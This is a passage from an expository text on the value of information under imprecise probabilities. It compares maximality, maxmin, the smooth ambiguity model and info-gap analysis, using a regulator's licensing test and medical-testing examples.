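The result is even odder in the licensing decision if the probability of danger could be anything from 1% to 10%. The regulator approves after a pass, but may approve or reject after a fail or without a test. Maximality rules out testing only if the test costs more than 8.9, and rules out refusing it only if someone offers her more than 3.26 to run it. Yet at every probability in her range, the test is worth between 0 and about 2.7. The gap is so wide because maximality compares the best that might follow from one choice with the worst that might follow from the other. It therefore gives her almost no guidance about what to pay, whereas maxmin expected utility gave her a price of 2.4.

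This is a serious weakness in the solution. Never requiring payment is better than sometimes requiring it, but a regulator who asked for advice about the test would learn very little from this result. The theorem shows only that accepting free information does not break a person's rule.

She could avoid the worst of this by settling open choices consistently. If she picked one distribution from her credal set and followed it throughout, Good's theorem would apply and she would never pay. She could also plan ahead. Under every distribution, the plan to take the bet however the coin lands is better, by exactly the fee, than the plan to pay the fee and then take the bet, so maximality applied to plans rules out paying. The claim that no plausible rule does better than permission therefore depends on Bradley and Steele's assumption that people choose step by step.

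### Trusting a better-informed self

A different diagnosis traces the conflict between imprecise beliefs and the value of evidence to how the decision-maker revises her beliefs. Under a reflection principle, roughly, a person's present opinions should fit the opinions she expects to have once she knows more. An inquiry is unreflective if her way of updating violates even a weak principle of this kind. On this diagnosis, the conflict arises in unreflective inquiries, where norms that apply to one moment at a time can make it irrational to gather free evidence. The proposed remedy is a norm that applies to her choices over time and makes gathering the evidence rational again. As with planning ahead, she keeps the same beliefs but judges a choice by more than how things look at that moment.

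Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, argues that people with imprecise beliefs do value evidence, in the sense that they defer to their better-informed selves. The obvious principle of deference is that if a person supposes her better-informed self has a certain probability range for an event, she should have that range too. This principle fails in the waiting problem, where she knows that her range for winning the selected bet will be 0.25 to 0.75 however the coin lands. The principle would make her adopt that range now, even though she knows the coin gives her exactly a 1/2 chance of winning.

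Molinari replaces it with a principle about bets. A bet is desirable if its expected value is positive under every distribution in the credal set. A person *strongly trusts* her better-informed self if supposing that this self would find a bet desirable always makes the bet desirable to her too. A weaker version requires only that, under the same supposition, she not find the other side of the bet desirable.

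With prior-by-prior updating, strong trust always holds if every distribution gives some probability to every possibility. After any result that would make her find a given bet desirable, the bet has a positive expected value under every distribution. If she supposes only that one of those results will occur, the bet's expected value under each distribution is an average of these positive values, so it is also positive.

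For a choice between two options, Molinari expresses an agent's trust in her better-informed self as a preference for a sealed box. The box contains a default option, but swaps it for the other option if her better-informed self would definitely prefer that. An agent who strongly trusts her better-informed self prefers the box to the default whenever a swap is possible. Suppose the regulator's default is to withhold approval. A pass would make her definitely prefer to approve, so the box amounts to approving after a pass and withholding after a fail. That is worth between 2.4 and 5.64 across her range, while always withholding is worth 0.

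In the waiting problem, the box doesn't help, because her better-informed self never has a definite preference and the box therefore contains whatever default she put in it. If the default is to take the bet, the box is worth 0.1, the same as taking the bet without seeing the coin. But maximality doesn't require her to stick to a default when she has no definite preference. So she can trust her better-informed self, in Molinari's sense, and still be allowed to pay to avoid seeing the coin. Molinari accepts that trust is a weaker way of valuing evidence than never paying to avoid it.

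The result also does not cover maxmin expected utility, whose supporters, he grants, may not accept his notion of desirability. Under that rule, her better-informed self prefers to decline either bet. A box that followed this preference would be worth 0, so she would rather have the bet.

### The case for precise probabilities

In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), Elga rejects imprecise beliefs, a step that Bradley and Steele treat as a last resort. He recognises the appeal of such beliefs, because some evidence seems too thin to justify one exact probability, however much computing power or brain enhancement we had. But he argues that no satisfactory decision rule goes with them.

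Elga's argument involves no information. Someone is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first wins $15 if a hypothesis is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. These are the two bets from the waiting problem at 25 times the stakes, and together they pay $5 for certain. Someone who assigns the hypothesis a single probability always wants at least one of the bets. But if her range of probabilities includes both 40% and 60%, each bet looks optional on its own, and a permissive rule allows her to refuse both. Elga finds it absurd that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money could knowingly pass up a sure $5.

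Maximality would exclude refusing both bets if she chose between all four combinations at once, because taking both is better by $5 under every distribution. But she chooses one bet at a time, and after refusing the first she may still refuse the second. Elga's objection also applies to maxmin expected utility if she judges each bet alone. If she looks ahead and counts the bets together, however, she takes both under that rule, because she foresees that she would take the second bet after taking the first, to secure the $5, but would refuse it after refusing the first and end up with nothing.

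She is therefore sure to get the $5 if her rule requires her to refuse the coin's information, but may not get it if her rule only permits refusal. So Elga's case is strongest against the rules that Bradley and Steele recommend. But it does not show which exact probability a person with thin evidence should have, and any figure she picks will be as hard to defend as before.

Free information can be unwelcome even when probabilities are precise. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that someone who maximises expected utility may be rationally required to refuse it if she is unsure that she will update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of danger at exactly 5%. She should still approve after a fail, but only by a small margin, since approving in the failed cases contributes 3.8 − 3.5 = 0.3 to her expected utility. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that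 she will overreact to a fail and withhold approval, the value of the free test is −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03. Neth argues that people have good reasons for this kind of doubt. But the regulator is guarding against a mistake in her reasoning, whereas the decision-maker in the waiting problem would pay to avoid choices that her own rule approves.

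## Information valued by the options it rules out

Maximality gave the regulator almost no guidance about what to pay for a test. She can assess the test in two other ways without picking a probability or a worst-case rule. She can calculate its Bayesian value under every distribution in her credal set and report the range, or she can count how many options the result makes inadmissible. The two measures can differ on whether a test has any value.

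Suppose the probability of danger could now be anything from 1% to 30%. The expected utility of approval then ranges from 8.9 to -23, so approving and withholding are both admissible.

### The range of ordinary values

To a Bayesian, perfect information is worth the smaller of the expected regrets from approving and from withholding, so

value of perfect information = min{100p, 10(1 − p)}

The value of perfect information rises from 1.0 at p = 0.01 to 9.09 at p = 1/11, then falls to 7 at p = 0.30. The regulator's usual test, which passes 60% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, is worth 74p − 4 when p is between 0.054 and 1/11, 6 − 36p when p is between 1/11 and 1/6, and nothing elsewhere, so its value ranges from 0 to 2.73. Both values peak at p = 1/11, where the two options tie.

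Iskandar (2026) studies this range for any finite number of options in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. Each option contributes a straight line like the two above, and the value of perfect information at each distribution is given by the lowest line there. A minimum of straight lines has no dips, so its lowest value is at an extreme point of the credal set, a distribution that is not a mixture of others in the set. Its highest value may be between extreme points.

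Imperfect tests are harder, because their value can peak or dip anywhere. A regulator whose two experts say 1% and 30% might value the test at each figure, get 0 both times and conclude that it is worthless, missing the value of 2.73 in the middle. Iskandar constructs a similar case, where partial information is worth 0 at both ends and about 0.36 in between. He also shows that if the same option is best under every distribution before the information arrives, the highest value is at an extreme point, so checking only those points will find it.

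Another mistake is to calculate bounds on expected value with and without the information, then subtract them. *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (Breese and Fertig, 2013) describes an algorithm that could be misused this way. For decision problems with interval probabilities, it returns the admissible options and bounds on expected value. With perfect information the regulator's expected utility is between 7 and 9.9, and without it a Bayesian's is between 0 and 8.9. Subtracting these bounds compares the two situations at different values of p. The resulting range, from -1.9 to 9.9, is too wide and wrongly suggests that the information might do harm.

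The range is easiest to use alongside a price. The *Plain-language glossary for practitioners*, which accompanies a paper on the method, calls a study "robustly worthwhile" if its value minus its cost is positive under every distribution, and "assumption-dependent" if the range of that difference includes zero. Perfect information at a price of 0.5 is robustly worthwhile for the regulator. The test is assumption-dependent at any price up to 2.73, and above that it is not worth buying at any probability in her range.

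Some cautious people would price the information differently. Iskandar gives an example with two options and two states, where one option pays 1 in the first state and -1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and nothing is known about the probabilities. The ordinary value of perfect information ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility and cannot randomise would pay up to 2, because the information raises her guaranteed payoff from -1 to 1. If she can toss a coin to choose between the options, her guaranteed expected payoff without the information is 0, so she would pay up to 1.

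### A chemotherapy example

Engineers and health economists have used ranges of this kind. *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* shows designers how to bound the value of more data when they do not know the relevant distributions, using the strength of a pressure vessel's material as an example.

Iskandar's main example is a standard test problem in health economics. A health service must choose whether to give chemotherapy patients ordinary care or a drug that reduces side effects, with a year of life in full health valued at £20,000. He forms twelve distributions by combining three estimates of the drug's effect, two of the risk that a patient needs hospital care, and two of the risk of dying there. Under his reference distribution, the drug is the better choice and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient.

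The value ranges from £84 to £514 over the whole credal set, but the highest value under any of the twelve distributions is £349. The £514 comes from a mixture of two of them under which the treatments tie, just as the regulator's values peak at 1/11. The higher figure is relevant only if mixtures belong in the credal set. Iskandar includes them, but someone who thinks that exactly one of the twelve distributions is right would take £349 as the maximum.

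If research is worthwhile only when perfect information is worth more than £250 per patient, the decision depends on the choice of distribution, because the reference figure of £329 is above that threshold but part of the range is below it. With a threshold of £50 or £800, the whole range is on one side and the choice of distribution makes no difference. Actual trials are worth less than perfect information. One with 2,000 patients in each arm is worth between £78 and £339 per patient across the twelve distributions, and mixtures could widen that range.

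The preferred treatment also varies across the distributions in the set. The drug is better under every distribution that uses the trial-only estimate of its effect, and ordinary care is better under every distribution that uses the most conservative estimate, so both treatments are admissible. A study of hospital mortality alone could not settle the choice because it would rule out neither estimate. A study that showed which of the two estimates was right would settle it.

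### Counting the options that are left

Iskandar points out that rules such as maximality give no single value for information without some further convention. Counting options is one such convention. Let A(C) be the set of admissible options when the credal set is C, and let Cₖ be the credal set after result k. Then

options ruled out by result k = (number in A(C)) − (number in A(Cₖ))

In the licensing decision, both options are admissible as long as the range for p includes values above and below 1/11 (9.1%). If the technology passes the test, the range moves from 1%–30% to about 0.5%–18%. If it fails, the range moves to 1.7%–43%. Both new ranges span 9.1%, so the test rules out neither option, whereas perfect information would always rule out one. A Bayesian with p = 1/11 would still pay 2.73 for the test.

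The strength a test needs to rule out an option follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of danger by the probability of the result for a dangerous system divided by its probability for a safe one. Under the most pessimistic distribution, p = 0.30, the odds of danger are 3 to 7, and the threshold odds are 1 to 10. To bring those odds below the threshold, a pass must multiply them by less than 7/30, or 0.23. A pass on the regulator's test multiplies them by 0.5. A test that passes 60% of safe systems would have to pass fewer than 14% of dangerous ones. To rule out approval, a fail would have to multiply the odds by more than 9.9, but a fail on the regulator's test multiplies them by 1.75.

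Repeating the test helps if the results are independent once we know whether the technology is safe. Two passes bring the top of the range down to 9.7%, which still leaves both options open. A third brings it down to 5.1% and rules out withholding. Counting the options ruled out therefore assigns all the value to the third pass, although each pass changed the odds by the same factor.

A regulator who orders three tests together cannot know in advance whether all three will be passes, the only outcome that would rule out an option. The probability of three passes is about 21% if p is 0.01 and 16% if p is 0.30, so the expected number of options ruled out ranges from 0.16 to 0.21. In the worst case, the tests rule out no options.

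### Aiming at the threshold

Some studies narrow the range for p without testing the technology, for example by revealing that one of the experts relied on faulty data. The table compares four possible findings. Its last column gives the most expected utility the regulator could lose by choosing the wrong remaining option, under any distribution left in the range. Before any study, this figure is 23.

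| Range after the study | Share of the original width removed | Admissible options | Most she could lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.08 | 76% | Approve | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.20 | 38% | Both | 12 |
| 0.08 to 0.10 | 93% | Both | 1.2 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 31% | Withhold | 0 |

The study that narrows the range for p the least settles the choice, while the one that narrows it the most does not. To decide, a regulator only needs to know whether p is above or below 1/11, which may be much easier to find out than the value of p. Disagreement among experts about whether p is 10% or 30% doesn't affect her present choice, because both values are above 1/11.

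Engineers still often measure width. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe each uncertain quantity by upper and lower bounds on its cumulative distribution, and measure the uncertainty of a result by the area between its bounds. To estimate how much learning more about an input would help, they "pinch" the input to a single distribution and recalculate. In one example they add two independent quantities, and pinching either removes about 47% of the area, even though one has twelve times the variance of the other.

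If nothing is known about whether the two quantities are related, pinching one of them removes anything from 0 to 65.6% of the area, depending on the distribution it is pinched to. The method has also been applied to the reliability of a dike, where even a large reduction in area may not help the owner decide whether to strengthen it.

There can be a good reason to measure information by how much it narrows a probability interval. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann (2008), in *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating*, consider designers who would prefer to measure information by its effect on the finished product's worth, but who must plan tests before they can calculate that effect. In their example, a system of three components has an expected probability of failure between 0.22 and 0.46. One component contributes 14% to 72% of the variance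 in the system's failure probability, another 24% to 70% and the third 1% to 25%, so Aughenbaugh and Herrmann give the third the lowest priority for testing.

If these designers later learn that the product is acceptable only when its failure probability is below, say, 0.3, they can do better by asking which tests might bring the whole range below or above 0.3.

### What the count leaves out

The number of options ruled out is not in the same units as the fee, so the regulator cannot subtract a fee of 2 from it. The number also does not reflect how much is at stake. In the table, the findings "0.02 to 0.20" and "0.08 to 0.10" both rule out nothing, but the most she could lose falls to 12 with the first and 1.2 with the second. With the narrower range, she could either approve or withhold without risking a large loss. Aiming at the threshold is therefore sound advice for reaching a decision,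 but the width of a range that straddles the threshold still matters because it limits how much she can lose by choosing wrongly.

The count also jumps, since a range of 1% to 9% leaves one option and a range of 1% to 9.2% leaves two. Ordinary values change gradually, as *Mathematical details for the imprecise-probability VOI definitions* proves for perfect information. Its general bound allows the regulator's value to change by at most 4 for each percentage point of p. Iskandar's tighter bound lowers that limit to 1, and when p is below 1/11 the regulator's value changes by exactly 1 per percentage point.

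A more serious flaw is that information can change a decision without reducing the number of admissible options. Suppose that the regulator's range is 6% to 8%, so that only approval is admissible. If the technology fails her test, the range moves to about 10%–13% and only withholding is admissible. One option is admissible before and one after, so the count is 0. Yet the test is worth between 0.44 and 1.92 under the distributions in her set, and she should not refuse it. For anyone with a single probability, the count is always 0, ties aside, however valuable the information is. The count measures only whether information ends indecision, which is one part of the information's value.

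The number of options ruled out also depends on how the regulator lists them. If she lists "refuse" and "postpone" separately, both with a payoff of 0, a study that settles the matter in favour of approval rules out two options instead of one. Suppose instead that she adds a pilot scheme with payoffs of 4.9 if the technology is safe and -50.1 if it is dangerous, which is half the payoff of approval less a small running cost. No probability makes the pilot the best of the three options, so E-admissibility excludes it from the start. Maximality keeps it, because it beats approval at p = 0.30 and withholding at p = 0.01. Narrowing the range to 1%–8% then rules out two options under maximality and one under E-admissibility.

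The number of options ruled out can also be negative. For the regulator who knows that the probability of danger is exactly 5%, only approval is admissible at first. The indicator light then dilates her range to 0–10%, which makes withholding admissible too. The count is therefore −1, although the light's ordinary value is between 0 and 0.5.

The regulator has one more fact than she had before, so the negative count does not represent a loss of knowledge. In *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), Bradley examines several ways to measure how informative a credal set is, and rejects the complaint that people who experience dilation become less informed in a way that discredits imprecise probabilities.

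## The smooth model: ambiguity aversion in degrees

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth ambiguity model, which covers the cases between maxmin expected utility and the Bayesian's single probability. It gives the regulator a single price for a piece of information, rather than a range of values or a count of options.

The model adds two things to the credal set. The first is a weight μᵢ on each candidate probability pᵢ, which expresses how plausible the decision-maker finds it. The second is an increasing function φ, which she applies to an act's expected utility under each candidate before averaging:

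V(a) = Σᵢ μᵢ × φ(EU(a, pᵢ))

If φ is a straight line, she ranks acts as a Bayesian would using the weighted average of the candidates. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, a unit of expected utility lost under a bad candidate hurts her more than a unit gained under a good one helps. She therefore dislikes acts whose expected utility depends on which candidate is right, which is what ambiguity aversion means in this model. Withholding approval has an expected utility of 0 under every candidate, so her aversion does not change how she values it.

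A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−λx), where the coefficient λ measures how averse she is. The worth of an act, in units of utility, is then the certain payoff she would accept in its place:

W(a) = −(1/λ) × ln Σᵢ μᵢ e^(−λ EU(a, pᵢ))

With this function, a fee lowers the worth of every act by exactly the amount of the fee. The value of information is therefore the worth of her best prospect with the information minus the worth of her best prospect without it.

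Suppose the probability of danger is either 0.02 or 0.13, and the regulator gives each equal weight. Approval has an expected utility of 7.8 in the first case and -4.3 in the second. A Bayesian averages these to 1.75 and approves. With λ = 0.1, approval is worth only 0.02, so the regulator still approves but is nearly indifferent.

As λ grows, W approaches the lowest expected utility. Call this m, and its weight μₘ. The sum in the formula is at least μₘe^(−λm), because that is one of its terms. It is at most e^(−λm), because no exponential in the sum is larger than this and the weights add up to 1. Therefore

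m ≤ W(a) ≤ m + (1/λ) × ln(1/μₘ)

The gap between the two bounds shrinks to zero as λ increases, for any μₘ above zero. Maxmin expected utility is therefore the limiting case. Epstein (2010), a critic of the model, accepts this in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*.

### Snow's results

Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, used an adaptation of the model to study what people would pay to reduce ambiguity. He found that information that reduces ambiguity has positive value to anyone averse to it, and that the value of resolving ambiguity completely rises with the amount of ambiguity and with the person's aversion to it.

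The value of resolving ambiguity depends heavily on what "resolving" means. Couture, Lemarié and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of information that reduces ambiguity on the use of pesticides*, adopt Snow's definition and point out that, like him, they assume a person ends up with a probability equal to the average of the candidates she started with. A regulator who gave equal weight to 2% and 13% would learn that the probability is 7.5%.

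Given that assumption, the reasoning is short. Expected utility is a straight line in p, so the average of an act's expected utilities over the candidates equals its expected utility at the average probability, p̄. When φ is concave, Jensen's inequality (the average of a concave function is never above the function of the average) implies that W(a) is at most EU(a, p̄). The value of resolving the ambiguity is

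max over a of EU(a, p̄) − max over a of W(a)

The first term does not depend on λ or on how far apart the candidates are. Spreading the candidates further around the same average, or making φ more concave, can only lower the second term. The difference is therefore never negative, and it never falls when ambiguity or aversion to it increases. Partly reducing the ambiguity also helps, because bringing the candidates closer together raises W.

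For the regulator with λ = 0.1, learning that the probability is 7.5% is worth 1.75 − 0.02 = 1.73. It is worth nothing to a Bayesian, who already acts on 7.5%. If the candidate probabilities are instead 2% and 18%, their average is 10%. Learning that the probability is 10% is worth 0 to the regulator, however averse she is to ambiguity, because she would withhold approval with or without that information. The value is positive only if the ambiguity affects an option she might otherwise want.

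### Learning which probability is right

A regulator who pays for a study usually hopes to learn which candidate probability is right, rather than their average. If the candidates are 2% and 13%, she will approve if the study reports 2%, for an expected utility of 7.8, and withhold approval if it reports 13%, for a utility of 0. Before the result is known, a Bayesian values this prospect at 3.9. The regulator, with λ = 0.1, values it at 3.16 because she also dislikes not knowing which result she will get. After subtracting the value each places on approval without the study, the study is worth 2.15 to the Bayesian and 3.14 to the regulator, so ambiguity aversion makes it more valuable here.

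If the candidates are 2% and 18%, the study leads to the same two payoffs, 7.8 and 0. But without it, both the Bayesian and the regulator would withhold approval, which is worth 0. The study is now worth 3.90 to the Bayesian and 3.16 to the regulator, so ambiguity aversion *lowers* its value.

The table gives the value of learning the probability for several levels of aversion. It also gives the value of the regulator's usual test.

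| λ | Learning whether p is 0.02 or 0.13 | The test, if p is 0.02 or 0.13 | Learning whether p is 0.02 or 0.18 | The test, if p is 0.02 or 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Bayesian) | 2.15 | 1.55 | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 3.52 | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 3.16 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.51 | 2.92 | 2.51 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.45 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Limit (maxmin) | 0 | 1.32 | 0 | 0 |

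The difference from Snow arises because he assumes that the information always leaves the person with the same known probability, the average, so aversion can only reduce the value of what she has without it. A regulator who will learn which candidate is correct doesn't yet know what the study will show, so aversion also lowers the value of having the study. Approving without the study has an expected utility of 7.8 or -4.3, a wider spread than the 7.8 or 0 she gets with it, so aversion lowers the value of approving by more and the study gains value. Withholding has the same expected utility under either candidate, so if that is her alternative, aversion lowers only the value of having the study.

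This also explains why the first column rises and then falls. Once λ is above about 0.101, the regulator no longer approves without the study, and more aversion then makes the study less attractive. Snow's second claim fails here even for the pair of candidates that seemed to support it.

In this model, learning which candidate is right never has negative value. For each candidate, the act she chooses after hearing it has at least as high an expected utility as any act she could have fixed beforehand. Because φ is increasing, the same holds after she applies φ and averages, which is Good's argument with φ added. But the value can shrink to zero, because in the limit she acts as if the highest candidate were certain. The test can still have value, because she would approve after a pass even at 13%.

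*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) describes the same pattern for a treatment that may fail, a decision with the same structure as the licensing one. Aversion makes a doctor more inclined to test first if she would otherwise treat, and less inclined if she would otherwise not treat. These effects reverse when the doctor does not know how likely the patient is to have the disease, because treatment is then the cautious option and the worst outcome is leaving a sick patient untreated. Aversion shifts the range of beliefs at which a doctor tests, but whether the range widens or narrows depends on the case.

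Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, find that the price of information rises with ambiguity aversion. They use a different model of ambiguity and consider a person who faces a bet on an urn and can pay to learn the odds. In one version she must bet whether or not she pays, and in the other she may decline the bet only if she has paid. They mention the option to decline without paying in a footnote but do not analyse it. That option accounts for the falling prices in the licensing decision. If the regulator had to approve unless she bought the study, and the candidates were 2% and 18%, a Bayesian would pay 4.90 for it and the regulator with λ = 0.1 would pay 7.61.

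The value of information also depends on how the model treats uncertainty about what the information will show. Couture and colleagues study a warning system that tells farmers whether the probability of a pest attack is in the upper or lower half of a range. The farmers weigh the best and worst probabilities in the range but treat the two warnings as having known, equal odds. Under these assumptions, the warning is worth at least as much as halving the range around its midpoint, and any extra value comes from the chance to change the decision. A regulator who follows the smooth model has no known odds for what the study will report, so she cannot separate the value of a narrower range from the value of being able to change her decision as neatly.

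### Aversion to the news itself

Some people decline free medical information that expected utility theory gives them no reason to refuse. *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity* (Hoy, Peter and Richter, 2014) cites studies in which between 9% and 20% of people at risk of Huntington's disease asked for a genetic test when clinics offered it free and anonymously. The paper explains this behavior with an altered form of the smooth model. It shows that an ambiguity-averse person never takes a free genetic test that would not change any decision. If the test might improve her decisions, she must weigh that gain against her dislike of the uncertain result.

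Hoy and colleagues change where φ applies. In the original model, a person dislikes not knowing her probability of illness whether or not she takes the test. They assume instead that someone who stays untested simply averages the possibilities, while someone who takes the test "lives through" the uncertainty, so they apply φ to the tested person's expected utility after each result.

Suppose the regulator's candidates are 2% and 8%, so she would approve in either case. In the original model, finding out which is right is worth 0, because she faces an expected utility of 7.8 or 1.2 whether or not she finds out. In the altered model, approving without finding out is worth the average, 4.5, while finding out first is worth 3.97 at λ = 0.1, so she would give up 0.53 to avoid learning something that would not change her decision. If the candidates are 2% and 13%, ambiguity aversion lowers the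 value of finding out from 2.15 to 1.41 in the altered model but raises it to 3.14 in the original.

Felder and Sevim (2024) find the same contrast in *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*. The original model raises the value of genetic information for people who think they are unlikely to carry a mutation, while an extended model that includes only uncertainty about the results lowers it. Li (2015) uses more general preferences and shows that aversion to partial information is closely related to ambiguity aversion when people are dynamically consistent.

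The altered model fits the low demand for tests, but it is an odd account of ambiguity aversion. It implies that unknown probabilities trouble people only if they are about to learn more. Ellsberg's subjects disliked the urn with the unknown mix even though nobody had offered to tell them its contents. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* makes a similar point, and adds that the altered model does not fully fit the original framework. Dread of bad news may be a better explanation for refusing tests than any attitude to probabilities.

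### Paying to avoid the name of the urn

In the original model, information can also have a negative value, but only when it is about something other than which candidate is right. In the two-urn bet, suppose the bettor puts half her weight on all ten black marbles being in X and half on all ten being in Y. The bet is worth 1 under both, so before she learns anything she values it at 1 whatever her λ.

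If she hears that the urn is X, the bet's expected value is 3 under one split and -1 under the other. Her weights stay equal, because the coin was as likely to select X under either split. She declines the bet if

½ × (e^λ + e^(−3λ)) > 1

which holds when λ is above about 0.61. Hearing Y has the same effect. A bettor who chooses step by step and has a λ above 0.61 therefore expects to end up with 0 instead of 1, and would pay up to 1 not to know. Below 0.61 she takes the bet whichever urn it is, and the information is worth 0. The value drops abruptly from 0 to -1 at the threshold, even though her attitude changes smoothly, because that is where her later choice flips.

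Under the smooth model, unlike maxmin expected utility, the bettor's response to the news depends on how plausible the extreme splits are and on the size of the stakes. If she spreads her weight evenly over all eleven possible splits, the threshold rises to about 1.69. If the bet wins 30 or loses 10, ten times the original stakes, the threshold with two extreme splits falls to 0.061. A bettor with the regulator's λ of 0.1 would therefore accept the news at the original stakes but pay up to 10 to avoid it at the higher ones. Planning ahead removes the problem at every λ, as it did under maxmin expected utility.

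### Epstein's criticism and the reply

A price such as 3.14 is only as reliable as the λ used to calculate it. Epstein argues that nothing justifies estimating the regulator's λ from her bets on urns and then using it for the licensing decision. This is the obvious way to find λ, and the model seems to allow it because φ is meant to describe her attitude and the weights her information.

In Epstein's main example, a ball drawn from a first urn decides how someone fills a second. The first urn holds 30 balls marked r and 60 marked b or g in an unknown mix. In a second scenario, the subject also knows that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. This reduces the ambiguity, so a bet on blue from the second urn should be worth more to her. Epstein shows that, on his reading of the model, the weights must be the same in both scenarios. The bet's value can then change only if φ does,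 but φ was supposed to be a fixed trait of the person.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's list of possible states leaves out what the subject learns about. They use a smaller first urn with six balls, two marked r and four marked b or g, and treat each of its five possible compositions as a separate candidate. Depending on the composition, the chance of drawing blue from the second urn is 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9 or 1/9. Learning that the first urn holds at least one b and one g rules out the two extremes. Updating the weights on the compositions by Bayes' rule, with φ unchanged, makes the bet on blue more attractive, as Epstein wanted.

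For example, if winning is worth 100, the five compositions have equal weight and λ is 0.1, the news raises the bet's worth from 23.3 to 29.6. A known chance of 1/3 would be worth 33.3. The gain of 6.3 comes from hearing good news, and it differs from the value of asking the question. Had the subject asked whether there was at least one of each, the answer might have been no, and the bet's worth would have fallen to 17.9. If she can only hold the bet, the question is worth exactly 0 to her in advance. Snow's results concern a move from a more ambiguous situation to a less ambiguous one, but valuing a real inquiry also means allowing for the less welcome answers.

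Another of Epstein's examples bears more directly on Snow. Suppose someone announces that the subject's weights were correct, so they are now known odds. Epstein argues that the announcement gives her no reason to change her weights or φ, so under the model she still treats a known lottery as ambiguous. By the same argument, a regulator who learned that a fair coin had set the probability at 2% or 13% would know that the overall chance of danger was 7.5%, yet would still value approval at 0.02. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that once the subject knows the composition of the first urn, all her weight belongs on a single candidate, and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. The regulator would then value approval at 1.75. The increase of 1.73 is her gain under Snow's definition, so his results depend on the reply being right on this point.

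Epstein had anticipated that defenders would enlarge the set of states. He objected that a critic could build a new example on each enlarged set, without end, and that the model's assumptions about bets on compositions would become impossible to check. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the states should cover whatever the person may learn, a rule that an analyst can apply before seeing anyone's choices. This answers the formal objection but makes it harder to settle on a price. If the regulator might also learn how the probability came about, weights on 2% and 13% do not fully describe her uncertainty, and analysts who allow for different announcements may arrive at different prices.

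The reply also shows only that φ *can* stay the same from one setting to another, not that people's φ does. A coefficient measured on small bets may be a poor guide to a licensing decision. The price of learning whether the probability is 2% or 13% falls from 3.14 to 1.35 when λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so an error in λ would matter.

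## Info-gap analysis and the value of reducing uncertainty

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option stops being good enough. It doesn't require weights on the candidate probabilities or a coefficient of aversion. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed it for problems such as whether a structure will hold under a poorly known load. Others have applied it to nature conservation, monetary policy and the inspection of shipping containers.

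Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, describes three ingredients.

- The *uncertainty model* is a family of sets around the estimate. Each set contains every value within some error h of the estimate. The sets grow as h grows, and at h = 0 only the estimate is left.
- The *system model* gives the payoff of each option for each value.
- The *performance requirement* r is the lowest payoff the decision-maker will accept.

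The robustness of an option is the largest error at which it still meets the requirement:

ĥ(a, r) = max{h : EU(a, p) ≥ r for every p within h of the estimate}

If the option fails even when the estimate is right, its robustness is 0.

Suppose the regulator estimates the probability of danger at 0.05. If that estimate could be off by up to h, the lowest expected utility of approval is 10 − 110 × (0.05 + h), or 4.5 − 110h. If she requires an expected utility of at least r, the robustness of approval, meaning the largest error at which it still meets that requirement, is (4.5 − r)/110. Approval tolerates an error of about 0.041 if she requires 0, and about 0.132 if she will accept −10. Withholding gives 0 whatever the probability of danger, so it tolerates any error if she requires 0 or less, but it cannot meet a higher requirement.

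### Robustness curves and opportuneness

A robustness curve plots the tolerated error against the requirement. Approval's curve slopes downwards because the regulator can tolerate less error when she demands more. It reaches zero at a requirement of 4.5, which is what approval is worth if her estimate is exactly right. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, makes the general point that estimated performance has zero robustness. Withholding is an exception, since its payoff does not depend on the estimate.

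The curves of two options can cross. For a class of linear models, Ben-Haim proves that this happens when the option that looks better on the estimate is also more sensitive to error. Approval looks better than withholding (4.5 against 0), but each percentage point of error lowers the value of approval by 1.1 and does not affect withholding. A regulator who requires more than 0 but less than 4.5 should approve, and one who would settle for 0 should withhold. She must therefore state her requirement before she can use the method to choose. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, expects people to go back and forth between the curve and the requirement before they settle on either.

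The same paper defines opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. If the regulator counts 8 as a windfall, she can get it only if p is 1.8% or less, which means her estimate must be too high by at least 0.032. Withholding can never produce a windfall. Higher robustness and a lower opportuneness figure are both better, but they can favour different options. Ben-Haim thinks most people will rank options by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning.

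### What a study adds

Ben-Haim measures the value of information in two ways. *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps* (2004) uses the gain in robustness at a given requirement. *Info-Gap Value of Information in Model Updating* (2001) uses the gain in performance at a given robustness, which Ben-Haim calls demand value.

Suppose a study lowers the regulator's estimate to 0.03. The largest error at which approval still meets a requirement of 0 then rises from 0.041 to 0.061, so robustness increases by 0.02. Alternatively, she can keep the tolerated error at 0.041 and raise the requirement from 0 to 2.2, which approval is still guaranteed to meet. This increase of 2.2 is the demand value, and she can compare it with a fee because it is in the same units as her payoffs.

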